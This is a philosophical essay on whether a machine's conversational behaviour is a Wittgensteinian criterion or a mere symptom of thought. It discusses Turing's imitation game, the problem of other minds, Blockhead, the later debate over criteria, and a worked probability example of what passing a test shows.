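# Behaviour as Criterion or Symptom of Thought in Machines

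## What a behavioural test of machine thought is asked to show

Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists have mostly approached the question of whether a machine could think by looking at behaviour. Someone questions the machine, someone judges the answers, and the verdict counts for or against the claim that the machine thinks. It is less clear why the verdict should count, and for how much. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria and symptoms helps to state the difficulty. Criteria are grounds for applying a word that belong to its meaning, while symptoms are things that experience has shown to accompany what the word names. Intelligent conversation could be either. If it is a symptom of thought, it is evidence of thought in the way that smoke is evidence of fire. If it is a criterion, the connection is closer, and anyone who accepts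 that a machine converses intelligently, has no special reason for doubt, and still refuses to say that it thinks has not understood the word.

### The imitation game

The best-known behavioural test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon dropped it. He argued that if its meaning lay in common usage, a Gallup poll could answer it, which is absurd, and he later called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. On the usual interpretation, which Graham Oppy and David Dowe defend in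 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the machine has to pass for a human being, against a human being who does everything possible to expose it. The interrogator may raise any subject. Turing's specimen questions include an addition sum (answered wrongly after thirty seconds), a chess ending and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge.

Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. These figures are part of a forecast, though people often treat them as the test's pass mark. Oppy and Dowe point out that the length of the questioning and the required success rate can be adjusted, so the test could be a good one even if the forecast proved wrong or a particular trial of a real program went badly.

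In January 1952 Turing discussed the subject again on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Digital Archive holds the script, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*. When Jefferson asked him for a mechanical definition, Turing replied, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and added that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, takes this remark to refute a very common account of the test, that thinking simply is matching a human being in the game.

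It is still unclear what Turing meant. In the 1950 paper he more than once called the game a "criterion", but nothing there ties the word to Wittgenstein's use of it. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, distinguishes three answers from the later literature. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thought. On the inductive view, which the philosopher James Moor put forward in 1976, success in the game is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. Proudfoot prefers a third view, on which a machine thinks if the players respond to it as a thinker. She bases this on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Turing's texts contain passages that support each view and probably cannot decide between them, so what passing would show has to be argued on its merits.

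### Other minds

People usually know their own thoughts without inferring them from anything, but they ascribe thoughts to others based only on what those others say and do. Philosophers call the question of what justifies this the problem of other minds. The problem is older than computers, and machines were part of it early on. Anita Avramides (2023), in *Notes to Other Minds*, quotes René Descartes asking whether he sees anything more than hats and coats that "could conceal automatic machines". A keener sense would not remove the problem. In her main article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Avramides cites A. J. Ayer's remark that telepathy would be no better than the telephone, since a person who came to share another's experience would still be having his own experience and not the other's.

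One traditional reply is an argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill reasoned that other people have bodies like his and show the same outward signs that he knows feelings cause in his own case, so they have feelings too. Critics objected that this generalises from a single instance. The argument is even weaker for a machine, which may produce the signs but has no body like Mill's. A more recent reply treats minds as physicists treat electrons, as unobserved things that best explain what people observe. It does not require a similar body, and its defenders have counted it an advantage that it can apply to other species and to beings whose thoughts and feelings are unlike ours. Both replies treat behaviour as evidence for something that lies behind it. Those who appeal to criteria deny that behaviour and mind are related in this way.

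Turing considered the objection that one could be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. He answered that the same would then hold of people, and that instead of arguing over it "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot interprets Turing's message in the 1952 broadcast as being that people should hold computers to no higher standard than they hold one another, since nobody examines a friend's brain under a microscope before accepting that the friend thinks.

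Turing's parity argument is a good reply to someone who demands certainty. It is less good against someone who doubts machines in particular, because people also know that other people were born, grew up, eat and sleep. The parity holds only if conversation is what justifies saying that other people think and these other facts add nothing, which is a substantial claim about how the word "think" works. Avramides also separates "thin" scepticism, about what another person is thinking on some occasion, from "thick" scepticism, about whether there is any mind there. Thick doubt about human beings is a philosopher's exercise that requires an evil demon or a mad scientist to set up, but sensible people have this doubt about machines without imagining any such scenario.

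### Four relations between passing and thinking

Suppose that a machine passes some demanding test of this kind. Oppy and Dowe list four relations in which its passing might stand to its thinking (they speak of intelligence, which makes no difference to the logic):

- Necessary and sufficient: whatever passes thinks, and whatever thinks would pass.
- Sufficient only: whatever passes thinks, though some thinkers might fail.
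- Defeasibly sufficient, which is their gloss on "criterion": passing is enough for the ascription of thought unless something overturns it.
- Probabilistic support: passing raises, by more or less, the probability that the machine thinks.

One of the notions the list relies on is entailment, which is easier to see in an everyday case. "Anna is an only child" entails "Anna has no brother" because the first can't be true if the second is false. If we later learn that Anna has a brother, we also learn that she is not an only child.

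Suppose a man has noticed over several years that when his neighbour's car is in the drive, she is usually at home. When he sees the car and concludes that she is in, he is reasoning inductively, because the meaning of "at home" involves nothing about cars. His inference is as reliable as the correlation he has observed. If she starts walking to work, the car will often be in the drive while she is out, and the inference will become less reliable.

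The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives a simpler case, in which someone believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey. This is a good reason, and it is enough in ordinary life. But if he learns that the lamp in the room has a tinted bulb, he no longer has much reason to think the wall is grey, even though it still looks grey. Robert Koons, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, defines such reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Information that overturns it is called a defeater, of which there are two kinds. An undercutting defeater, such as the tinted bulb, removes the support for the belief but leaves the wall's colour open. A rebutting defeater, such as a tin of white paint with a receipt for last week's decorating, is a reason to think that the wall is not grey. *Justification and Defeat* draws a wider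 contrast between "conclusive" reasons, which entail what they support, and "prima facie" reasons, which create a presumption in its favour.

By Koons's definition, however, the inference from the car is defeasible too, so the fact that a verdict can be overturned does not show whether the ground for it was a criterion or a symptom. Criteria and symptoms differ in why they support a verdict. The car supports "she is at home" because of what the man has observed. It is much harder to say what observations could have taught anyone that grey-looking walls are mostly grey, since any check on a wall's colour would rely at some point on how something looked. The look seems to be part of how people learn and explain the word "grey". Those who take behaviour to be a criterion of thought make a similar claim about "think".

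Oppy and Dowe suspect that the criterial and the probabilistic relation are "perhaps not importantly distinct". They may well be right if the only issue is how confident a judge should be after a test, since a judge could be equally confident on either account. But the accounts differ over what is going on when someone rejects the verdict. On the probabilistic account, he has misjudged the odds or has different odds of his own, whereas on the criterial account he has misused a word. Oppy and Dowe also explain a criterion in terms of entailment: passing the test, together with other truths that do not mention the mind, would entail that the machine thinks. This differs from what "defeasible" normally conveys, which is support that is good until something defeats it.

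Few people defend the claim that a machine must pass the test in order to think, and Turing did not. He allowed that machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does, and so might fail the test. He replied that this objection need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Oppy and Dowe add the example of a thinking machine that refuses to lie, which the interrogator can identify by asking whether it is a machine.

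Sufficiency has had more supporters. The standard objection to it is Ned Block's imagined creature, now known as Blockhead, which looks like a human being but is controlled by a vast tree of stored responses, with an entry for every discriminable input at each stage of its life. It behaves as a thinking person would, but in Block's view it has the intelligence of a toaster. Logical sufficiency is a claim about every possible case, so it cannot be defended by replying that nobody could build Blockhead. The practical obstacles do affect how far a test deserves trust in the actual world. Newman and Turing said in 1952 that a brute search of that sort might take a computer thousands of millions of years, and Drew McDermott has since calculated that a table for a conversation of only fifty exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> nodes. But these obstacles exclude one way of faking thought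 and leave others open, as Oppy and Dowe concede. One can also deny that Blockhead lacks intelligence, and Oppy and Dowe do not think this denial obviously wrong.

Whatever one thinks of Blockhead, Wittgenstein's distinction between symptoms and criteria has little application to either of these relations. If passing a test entailed thinking, a machine could not pass by pretending to think, and no later discovery could change the verdict except the discovery that it had not really passed. Symptom and criterion become competing accounts of what passing shows only once someone accepts that a machine might pass and the question of whether it thinks still be open.

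### To entitle and to guarantee

A test could settle the question of whether a machine thinks in either of two senses. It may entitle people to say that the machine thinks, unless there is a special reason against it, or it may guarantee that the machine thinks. A receipt, for example, entitles a shopkeeper to say that a customer has paid, and it would be odd, even insulting, for him to go on doubting without a special reason. It does not guarantee payment, because receipts can be forged.

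Passing a test that is logically sufficient for thinking guarantees that a machine thinks, whereas meeting a defeasible criterion entitles us to conclude that it does unless other evidence defeats that conclusion. Probabilistic support may also entitle us to the conclusion if it is strong enough, though how strong it must be is a further question. Turing's commentators disagree about which kind of claim he made. Oppy and Dowe read him as claiming only that a machine's ability to hold a conversation with us gives us "good grounds" to suppose that it has intelligence of our kind. Proudfoot reads him as making success in the game a sufficient condition of thinking.

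Arguments about machines tend to confuse a guarantee of thought with evidence of it. A critic uses Blockhead to show that a test does not guarantee thought, then concludes that passing it shows nothing. But a test can be evidence without being a guarantee, as a receipt is evidence of payment even though it could be forged. The philosopher John McDowell holds that when a criterion is really satisfied, the thing it is a criterion for is present, and that in cases of deception the criterion only seems to be satisfied. On this view, a satisfied criterion does guarantee thought, but a judge reading a transcript may not be able to tell whether it is satisfied or only seems to be.

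### A machine under questioning

One hypothetical case is enough to compare these views. A conversational machine has held its own through months of questioning by mathematicians, lawyers, novelists and psychologists, on their own subjects and one another's. It has followed their objections, taken back mistakes and made jokes that some of them found funny. Nobody yet knows anything about how it works.

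Oppy and Dowe observe that the strength of a test's evidence depends on the amount of questioning, the skill of the people involved and the number of separate sessions, and that enough long sessions can make the chance of a lucky pass as small as one likes. Months of questioning by experts therefore make luck an unlikely explanation for a pass. The ignorance about the mechanism is artificial, since the engineers who build such systems know a good deal about them, but it isolates what behaviour contributes when no other evidence is available and leaves room for later discoveries about the mechanism. The arrangement is closer to an oral examination than to the imitation game, because nobody has to mistake the machine for a person. Turing himself noted that the game without the second player is a viva voce, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt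 it parrot fashion".

The question about this machine is whether it thinks, meaning whether it follows an argument, believes what it asserts and works things out. Whether it feels anything or is conscious is a separate question. Turing distinguished the two when he granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone must solve it before answering his own question. The distinction is older than Turing. Avramides records that Nicolas Malebranche considered conjectures about another man's thoughts more certain than conjectures about his sensations. Not everyone accepts it. Jefferson, whom Turing was answering, would not grant that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote sonnets "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and anyone who agrees with him cannot decide whether a machine thinks without first deciding whether it feels.

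Wittgenstein's examples are often about pain, which is on the other side of this line. A child in pain cries before it has words for what is wrong, and other people respond to the cry without first forming a hypothesis. Nothing quite like that cry goes with noticing a gap in a proof. What he wrote about pain may also hold for thought, but showing that takes a further argument.

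## Criterion and symptom in Wittgenstein's writings

Wittgenstein introduced the two terms as a pair in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934. He was asking how one person can tell that another has toothache. He writes that when we learnt to say this of people, our teachers pointed out certain kinds of behaviour, such as holding one's cheek. If someone later notices that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever people behave like this, he can say that a man has toothache because he sees the patch. He can justify this by explaining that the patch has always accompanied the behaviour.

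The same question about the behaviour is much harder to answer. Someone asked how he knows that a man holding his cheek has toothache may say that he holds his own cheek when he has it. But Wittgenstein thinks he will be at a loss to explain why another man's toothache should go with cheek-holding just because his does, since he has come down to conventions. He might add that people who hold their cheeks say they have toothache when asked what is wrong, but that only connects holding the cheek with saying certain words. This matters for a machine that only converses, because checking its words by asking it further questions would only connect words with words.

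Wittgenstein then gives a medical example, using "angina" as German speakers do, for a throat infection and not the heart condition. Suppose medical science calls angina an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Someone who says that a man has angina because the bacillus is in his blood has given the criterion, which Wittgenstein also calls the "defining criterion". Someone who points to the man's inflamed throat has given a symptom, which Wittgenstein defines as a phenomenon that experience has taught us coincides, in some way or other, with the defining criterion. To say that a man has angina if he has the bacillus is therefore a tautology, or a loose way of stating the definition, but to say that he has it whenever his throat is inflamed is a hypothesis.

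On this definition, a symptom always depends on a criterion. Nobody could have discovered that inflamed throats go with angina without some other way of telling who had angina. Wittgenstein adds that the division is less clear in practice. If asked which phenomenon was the criterion and which a symptom, most people could answer only by making an arbitrary decision. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which is which, and he thinks this need not be a deplorable lack of clarity, since in general we neither use language by strict rules nor learn it by them.

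### Rain, and the passage from one role to the other

The contrast returns in remark 354 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. He imagines someone who argues that everything is a symptom. We know from experience that a falling barometer goes with rain, but, this person argues, we also connect rain with feeling wet and cold, or with certain visual impressions, only from experience. The sensations seem no better placed than the barometer, especially as they can deceive us. Wittgenstein replies that the false appearance is an appearance of rain by definition.

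An example may clarify this very compressed reply. A man walking past a garden at night feels drops from a sprinkler and thinks that it is raining. He is wrong, but his false impression is one of rain, because drops falling on the skin are part of what people learn to call rain. If he expects rain because the barometer falls, and the day stays dry, he is wrong again, but nothing has felt or looked like rain. People understood the word "rain" long before there were barometers.

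Crispin Wright's *Second Thoughts about Criteria* (1984) gives an argument that the grounds for a statement cannot all be symptoms, that is, grounds we know to be good only from experience. Suppose they were all symptoms. To learn from experience that a barometer reading is a good ground for saying that it is raining, we would need another way of telling that it was raining. We would have to learn from experience that this second ground was good too, which would require a third, and so on without end. We could then never recognise any occasion as one on which the statement was justified, so some grounds must count as good without empirical support. Wright offers the argument on behalf of philosophers who explain the meaning of a statement by what would justify asserting it.

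Wittgenstein blames the belief that there are only symptoms on a fluctuation between the two roles, and he returns to it in remark 438 of Zettel, a posthumous collection of his remarks. People very often treat a phenomenon now as a symptom of something and now as a criterion of it, he says, and mostly don't notice that the meaning of the word has changed. Scientists like to turn phenomena that they can measure exactly into defining criteria, and people then suppose that someone has at last found the real meaning, which he thinks has caused a great deal of confusion. When a measurable phenomenon does take over as the criterion, the word's older meaning becomes more or less obsolete. People reassure themselves that one concept is simply more exact than the other, and overlook that the exact and the inexact concept are related differently in each case. He still keeps the distinction, and says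 in remark 466 that logical criteria and symptoms are separate, though not always sharply separated.

Other remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations* deal with matters closer to thinking. In remark 377 Wittgenstein asks what the criterion is for the redness of a mental image. He answers that for someone else's image it is what that person says and does, and that there is none for one's own. In remark 376 he considers two people silently reciting the alphabet. We might find the same process in both their larynxes, but nobody taught us the phrase "to say such-and-such to oneself" by pointing to a process in the larynx or the brain. According to remark 344, our criterion for it is what the person tells us and the rest of their behaviour, and we only apply the phrase to someone who can speak in the ordinary sense. Remark 580 makes the more general and much better known claim that an inner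 process needs outward criteria. Wittgenstein means that there must be some public way of telling when a word for such a process applies, though the remark is easily misread as claiming that inner processes are just behaviour.

### What a criterion is not

In the angina example, the criterion is also the definition. In the toothache example it is not, because nobody would define toothache as holding one's cheek, and a stoical patient may have toothache without showing it. A criterion may be only one of several grounds for applying a word, so it need not cover every case as a definition does. In remark 404, Wittgenstein speaks of a great variety of criteria for personal identity.

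A criterion also differs from a logically sufficient condition. If a man has been murdered, he is dead, but no doctor certifies a death by first establishing a murder, because it was murder only if the man died. A criterion must have a place in how people learn a word or justify using it, while a sufficient condition need not. Wittgenstein's readers disagree about whether a criterion must also be sufficient.

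Strong trust in a piece of evidence does not make it a criterion. Lars Hertzberg, in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, gives the example of a goal in football, where the criterion is that the ball passes the goal line while in play. Someone outside the stadium who hears the crowd roar may be more confident than the referee that the home team has scored, but the roar is only evidence of a goal. A community's agreement to rely on something is not enough either. Wright imagines people who by convention treat early snowdrops as a good reason for saying that March will be dry, and observes that such a convention would be hard to distinguish from a superstition. He means this as a challenge to those who appeal to criteria, because it suggests that a convention cannot by itself make it reasonable to infer one thing from another.

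Part of the answer is that these people know what a dry March is without thinking of snowdrops. A neighbour who ignored the flowers and waited to see whether it rained would understand the word "dry" as well as they did. But if someone saw a man screaming with his hand caught in a door, had no reason to suspect a trick, and asked what screaming had to do with pain, it would be natural to wonder whether the person asking knew what "pain" meant. This shows that the connection between screaming and pain belongs to the meaning of "pain", but it doesn't fully answer Wright because it doesn't show why people are right to rely on that connection.

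### A fever, a wince and a sum

A temperature of 39 degrees is a symptom of influenza, since doctors had to find out that the two go together, but it looks more like a criterion of fever. So whether something is a criterion or a symptom depends on what it is a criterion or symptom of. Fever also illustrates the fluctuation between criteria and symptoms that Wittgenstein describes in Zettel. Before they had thermometers, people recognised fever by hot skin, shivering and a flushed face. Once doctors could measure temperature, they went by the reading instead, and a hot forehead became a reason to fetch the thermometer.

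Even so, the temperature reading does not quite define fever. A runner can reach 39 degrees at the end of a race, and a doctor will not say that he has a fever, because his body has only failed to lose heat fast enough. One could say that the reading is a criterion of fever, overridden in this case by the race. Or one could say that doctors now define fever by how the body regulates its temperature, and that the reading has become a symptom. Doctors manage well enough without choosing between these descriptions.

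A wince is a more familiar example, and it is closer to Wittgenstein's main concern. Peter Hacker argues in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing That Someone Is in Pain* that a cry of pain in circumstances of injury is a manifestation of pain and a logical criterion of it, rather than a sign that people have found by experience to be correlated with pain. The same seems to be true of a wince when the dentist touches a bad tooth. But people also wince at bad puns and at other people's embarrassment, so the facial movement is a criterion of pain only in certain circumstances. By contrast, if a man always hums when his back hurts, his humming is a reliable symptom of pain for his wife, who has learnt what it means. A visitor who thinks he is just humming has missed something about the man, but understands the word "pain" perfectly well.

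The sum is the hardest of the three, because people may take a correct answer to show several things. It might show that someone can add. One right answer could be luck or memory, but right answers to a wide range of unfamiliar sums are what we call being able to add. Nobody first identified the ability in some other way and then found that right answers went with it. A correct answer might also show that someone has worked the sum out in his head. In remark 364 Wittgenstein imagines a person who does a sum in his head and uses the result to build a bridge or a machine. An interlocutor insists that there must have been calculation, since the correct result would otherwise be inexplicable. The interlocutor is treating the answer as a symptom, an effect of something hidden.

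In remark 385 Wittgenstein asks whether anyone could learn to do sums in his head without ever having done written or spoken ones, and what would then count as a criterion for being able to do it. He suspects that in such a case we might no longer be willing to speak of calculating in the head. If he is right, the answer counts as a criterion only because it comes from someone who can also do sums on paper and, if asked, say how he got the result. An examiner who talks to a machine for months can ask for its working as well as its answers, which is one reason a long conversation supports a verdict better than a list of correct results.

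### From Malcolm to Hacker

Wittgenstein did not set out a theory of criteria. Hertzberg counts 41 remarks in the *Investigations*, out of more than a thousand, that contain the word. Of these, 39 are about things people ascribe to persons, such as sensations, understanding and the ability to read, and in 21 of them Wittgenstein asks what the criterion for something is. He often leaves the reader to answer, and sometimes he suggests that there is no criterion. On Hertzberg's account, he expected people to be familiar with the word, and he meant roughly the answers they would give to questions like "When do we say...?" or "What is meant by calling something...?"

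The theory came from his commentators. Hertzberg traces it to Norman Malcolm's 1954 review of the *Investigations*. Malcolm held that a satisfied criterion puts a matter beyond question. But he denied that a description of someone's behaviour logically implies that the person is in pain, since the person might be rehearsing for a play. Much of the later debate is about whether these two claims can both be true.

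Malcolm also thought that Wittgenstein had undermined the argument from analogy for other minds. *New Criteria for Pain* (Cashell, 2011) reports that Malcolm traced the trouble to the natural assumption that we learn about mental states only by looking inward. On Cashell's account, Wittgenstein objected that if I identified a sensation merely by attending to it, nothing independent of me would distinguish identifying it correctly from only seeming to, so whatever I decided was right would be right. I would then have no settled concept of pain to extend to other people. This objection goes deeper than the usual complaint that the argument from analogy generalises from a single case, and it explains why Wittgenstein's readers hoped for so much from criteria. If public behaviour belongs to the meaning of "pain" from the beginning, we don't need to infer from our own case to anyone else's.

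In 1959 Rogers Albritton wrote that criteria for Wittgenstein are primarily ones that people accept, adopt or introduce in using certain expressions. Hertzberg thinks this gives too much weight to deliberate choice, because people who take part in a practice often find its criteria given, and may have to reflect before they can say what the criteria are. Albritton retracted part of his account in a postscript to the paper's 1966 reprint. Sydney Shoemaker's 1963 book on self-knowledge and personal identity described criteria as direct, non-inductive evidence. Gordon Baker made the most ambitious use of the notion in 1974, when he based what he called Constructive Semantics on it and hoped this would replace the outlook behind most existing theories of meaning.

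By 1984 Wright could speak of an orthodoxy, citing Hacker's *Insight and Illusion* (1972), Baker and Graham McFee. This orthodoxy ascribes five features to criteria. Wright names three of them, and the other two can be called "multiplicity" and "publicity".

- Knowledge: by recognising that the criteria for a statement are satisfied, one can come to know that it is true, and the sceptic cannot undermine this knowledge.
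- Meaning: the criteria for a statement are necessarily good evidence for it, and in this way they fix its content.
- Multiplicity: a statement typically has several criteria.
- Publicity: whether a criterion is satisfied is always a public matter.
- Defeasibility: someone who knows that the criteria are satisfied may still have or acquire further information that takes away the justification for the statement.

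The passages from Wittgenstein support these features unevenly. The toothache example is good evidence for the meaning feature. The discussion of personal identity supports multiplicity, and the remarks on mental images and inner processes support publicity. The knowledge feature has weaker support, since Wittgenstein is mostly describing how people use words in these passages and not trying to refute a sceptic. Defeasibility is the hardest feature to find in them.

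Wright helped to develop the notion of a criterion in a 1978 lecture but later doubted both its coherence and its origin in Wittgenstein. He credits some of his doubts to rereading Albritton's postscript, though he hesitates to attribute them to Albritton. Baker and Hacker were among those who wrote to him, without success, to persuade him that his first thoughts had been best. According to Hertzberg, interest in criteria faded quickly from the early 1980s. Malcolm mentions them only in passing in his 1986 book, and the posthumous collection of Baker's later essays hardly discusses them.

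Hacker, however, still defends the notion of a criterion, and he applies it to belief as well as to pain. He warns against generalising from pain. "It hurts" extends a natural cry, but there is no natural cry for "I believe that she is in the garden". Saying this builds on the ability to assert that she is in the garden. A sincere assertion, in an appropriate context, is then a criterion for saying that the speaker has the belief. This partly extends Wittgenstein's remarks on pain to thought, and it makes conversation the right place to look for criteria of thought. It also depends heavily on sincerity, which is harder to establish for a machine than for a person.

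### The defining criterion

The angina passage is awkward for the view that criteria are defeasible. If having the bacillus defines angina, then someone who has the bacillus has angina, whatever else doctors find out. If they discover that the laboratory mixed up its samples and the patient never had the bacillus, then the criterion was not satisfied. This is unlike the case of the tinted bulb, where the wall really does look grey. Hertzberg's examples are like the angina case. He says that we may be mistaken if we judge that a person has died from the fact that she no longer moves, but not if we judge it from the stopping of her heart, where that is the criterion.

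One way to deal with this is to treat the angina example as a simplified model. Wittgenstein says he introduces the terms "criterion" and "symptom" to avoid certain elementary confusions, and soon afterwards he calls the comparison of language with an exact calculus very one-sided. Hertzberg thinks the passage has guided the debate in ways that Wittgenstein's own use of "criterion" does not warrant. This is plausible, but it does not positively support defeasibility.

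The toothache example is more promising, because people also hold their cheeks for other reasons. If holding one's cheek is a criterion, it seems that a criterion can be satisfied when there is no toothache. McDowell would reply that in those cases it only seems to be satisfied. The remark about rain is open to the same two readings. Wittgenstein allows that an appearance of rain can be false, and he holds that a definition makes it an appearance of rain. He does not say whether the criterion for rain was satisfied when the man stood under the sprinkler.

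Wittgenstein's texts give good support to the claim that some grounds belong to the meaning of a word, but much less to any particular account of what happens when those grounds mislead us. The defeasible criterion is therefore better regarded as a proposal by Malcolm, Baker and Hacker, to be judged on its merits, than as a view Wittgenstein plainly held.

The proposal also has an internal difficulty. Wright points out that if a kind of ground can mislead us once, it can in principle mislead us so often that people would rightly stop relying on it, which makes it hard to see how it could be necessarily good evidence. He suggests that a weaker notion may survive, in which criteria still fix the content of a statement and need no support from experience, but experience could discredit them. His regress argument requires only this weaker notion, because it shows only that we cannot confirm every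 ground by observation.

The choice matters for the machine that has conversed well through months of questioning. If conversation is related to thinking as the bacillus is to angina, the machine thinks, whatever engineers discover about its workings, and so does Blockhead. If conversation is more like holding one's cheek, and criteria are defeasible, we are entitled to say that the machine thinks, but we may have to take it back. If conversation is like the inflamed throat, it is a symptom, and by Wittgenstein's definition we must have learned from experience that it goes with thinking. To learn that, we must sometimes have been able to recognise thinking in some other way, so anyone who takes the machine's conversation to be only a symptom needs to say what the criterion is. The obvious candidates are a process in the brain and a private experience, but Wittgenstein's remarks on the silent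 alphabet and on inner processes count against both.

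## Behaviour as inductive evidence of thought

Anyone who treats a machine's conversation as a symptom of thought needs a reason from experience to connect the two. The best-known attempt to give one for the Turing test is James Moor's *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can do well in the imitation game. As Shieber (2007) reports in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Moor objected that if the first question is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the second is a good replacement for it. Moor thought that people care about the game only because success in it has some connection with what they ordinarily call thinking.

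He took the connection between behaviour and thought to be evidential. In 2001 he wrote that if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have "good inductive grounds for attributing intelligence or thinking to it". *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes this together with his earlier account of why he believes that other people think. He explains their actions with a theory that includes their ability to think and "postulates a number of inner information processes". He saw no reason why he couldn't use the same method to come to know that a computer thinks.

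The word "inductive" covers two kinds of argument here. The man who concludes from his neighbour's car that she is at home generalises from times when he saw the car and also knew she was in. Moor's argument is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do, even if nobody has observed what the hypothesis describes. On both arguments, behaviour makes thought more probable but is not part of the meaning of "think", so both fall under the symptom reading, though they face different difficulties.

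Proudfoot objects that Moor has misread Turing. In the 1952 broadcast Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Turing also remarked that once one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards it as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. This remark supports Proudfoot's view that no inner process constituted thinking for Turing better than the rule against looking behind the scenes does. Judges who may not examine a machine's method could still be judging what goes on inside it, just as judges at a blind tasting can't see the label but still judge the wine. Even if Moor is wrong about Turing, he could be right that passing the test is evidence of thought.

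### From one's own case to a machine

Mill's argument from analogy started from two things he could observe in other people, their bodies and their conduct. A machine that only converses shows something like the conduct but lacks the body. To extend the argument to the machine, one has to show that the body doesn't matter, which is hard to do from one's own case. A man may know that he thinks without knowing which of his features make him able to. He might be able to think because he has a brain, because he learnt to talk among other speakers, or because he processes information in a certain way. His ignorance matters little when he judges other people, because they resemble him in nearly every respect and so probably have whichever feature is needed. A machine resembles him in only a few respects, so the conclusion depends on a guess about which ones count. Wright calls the argument from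 analogy "very weak" even as an argument about people.

One could require a machine to resemble us more closely. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, holds that the only way to know whether another body has a mind is to be that body, and that in practice we all use some form of the Turing test on one another. But to pass his version, a candidate must be able to do everything that a body with a mind can do, which is far more than typing replies. A robot that passed would have some of the resemblance to us that Mill's argument needs, though its insides might still be quite unlike ours.

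Inference to the best explanation supports the hypothesis that a machine thinks if that hypothesis leads us to expect the conversation we observe and rival hypotheses do so less well. The machine need not resemble anyone. The rival hypotheses about human beings are mostly philosophers' inventions, such as the evil demon, whereas those about machines describe ordinary engineering. The program may be matching patterns in what the questioner types, or it may be a large language model, trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a text will continue.

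It isn't obvious that statistical prediction is a rival to thought as an explanation of the conversation. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) compares the claim that human cognition is nothing but the result of neurons firing with the claim that the apparent cognition of a language model is nothing but the result of statistical prediction. Few people conclude from the claim about neurons that human beings don't think. A description of the machinery competes with the hypothesis of thought only if such machinery could produce the conversation without doing anything that amounts to thinking. Anyone who infers thought as the best explanation therefore needs at least a rough idea of what amounts to thinking.

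### How much a pass is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much evidence of thought a pass provides. Suppose that 100,000 machines take a test and 1,000 of them think. If a thinker has an 80 per cent chance of passing, since some will be too honest or too odd to seem human, 800 thinkers pass. If a non-thinker passes once in 1,000 attempts, 99 of the 99,000 non-thinkers also pass, and about 89 per cent of the machines that pass are thinkers. But if non-thinkers pass half the time, 49,500 of them pass, and only about 1.6 per cent of the machines that pass are thinkers.

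If *p* is the proportion of thinkers among the machines tested, *a* is a thinker's chance of passing and *b* is a non-thinker's, the probability that a machine which has passed is a thinker is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). How strongly a pass supports the conclusion that the machine thinks depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 800 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

| Proportion that think (invented) | Thinkers that pass (invented) | Non-thinkers that pass (invented) | Probability that a machine which passes thinks |
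|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1 in 2 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 1 in 2 | 62% |

Halving a thinker's chance of passing makes little difference. The proportion of thinkers that judges assume at the start matters a great deal, and people who disagree about machines will often disagree about it, but a test cannot change that assumption. A better test can lower the rate at which non-thinkers pass, and the value of a pass as evidence depends mainly on that rate.

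A machine that doesn't think could pass the Turing test for two reasons. Shieber breaks the reasoning behind the test into two steps, from passing the test to producing sensible replies, and from producing sensible replies to being intelligent. The first step can fail through luck or a gullible judge. He gives the example of a machine whose random keystrokes happen to spell out plausible answers. The second step can fail if a machine replies sensibly by some means that involves no thought.

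Oppy and Dowe can answer failures of the first kind with their point that a machine is very unlikely to pass by luck over many long sessions with skilled participants. They think Moor misses this because he writes as if a rigorous test were a single pass-or-fail event. On their view, one short run against inexpert opponents justifies only a small increase in confidence, which later runs could quickly reverse. They also suggest letting judges report probabilities instead of a verdict, so that each run gives more information.

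The invented figures support this, provided that the runs are independent. In the unfavourable case, where a non-thinker passes half the time, a machine that passes ten times out of ten has about a 53 per cent chance of being a thinker, and one that passes twenty times out of twenty has a chance of over 99 per cent.

Suppose instead that non-thinkers still pass half the time overall, but only because half of them have a design that always passes and the other half never pass. Repeating the test then helps very little. However many sessions the judges hold, 49,500 non-thinkers pass them all, and even if all 1,000 thinkers do too, the probability that a surviving machine thinks stays just under 2 per cent. More sessions rule out luck, but they can't expose a machine that consistently passes for some reason other than thought, such as having learnt its replies from people who do think. Only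 a different kind of questioning could do that, which is why Oppy and Dowe's demand for skilled participants matters more than their demand for many runs.

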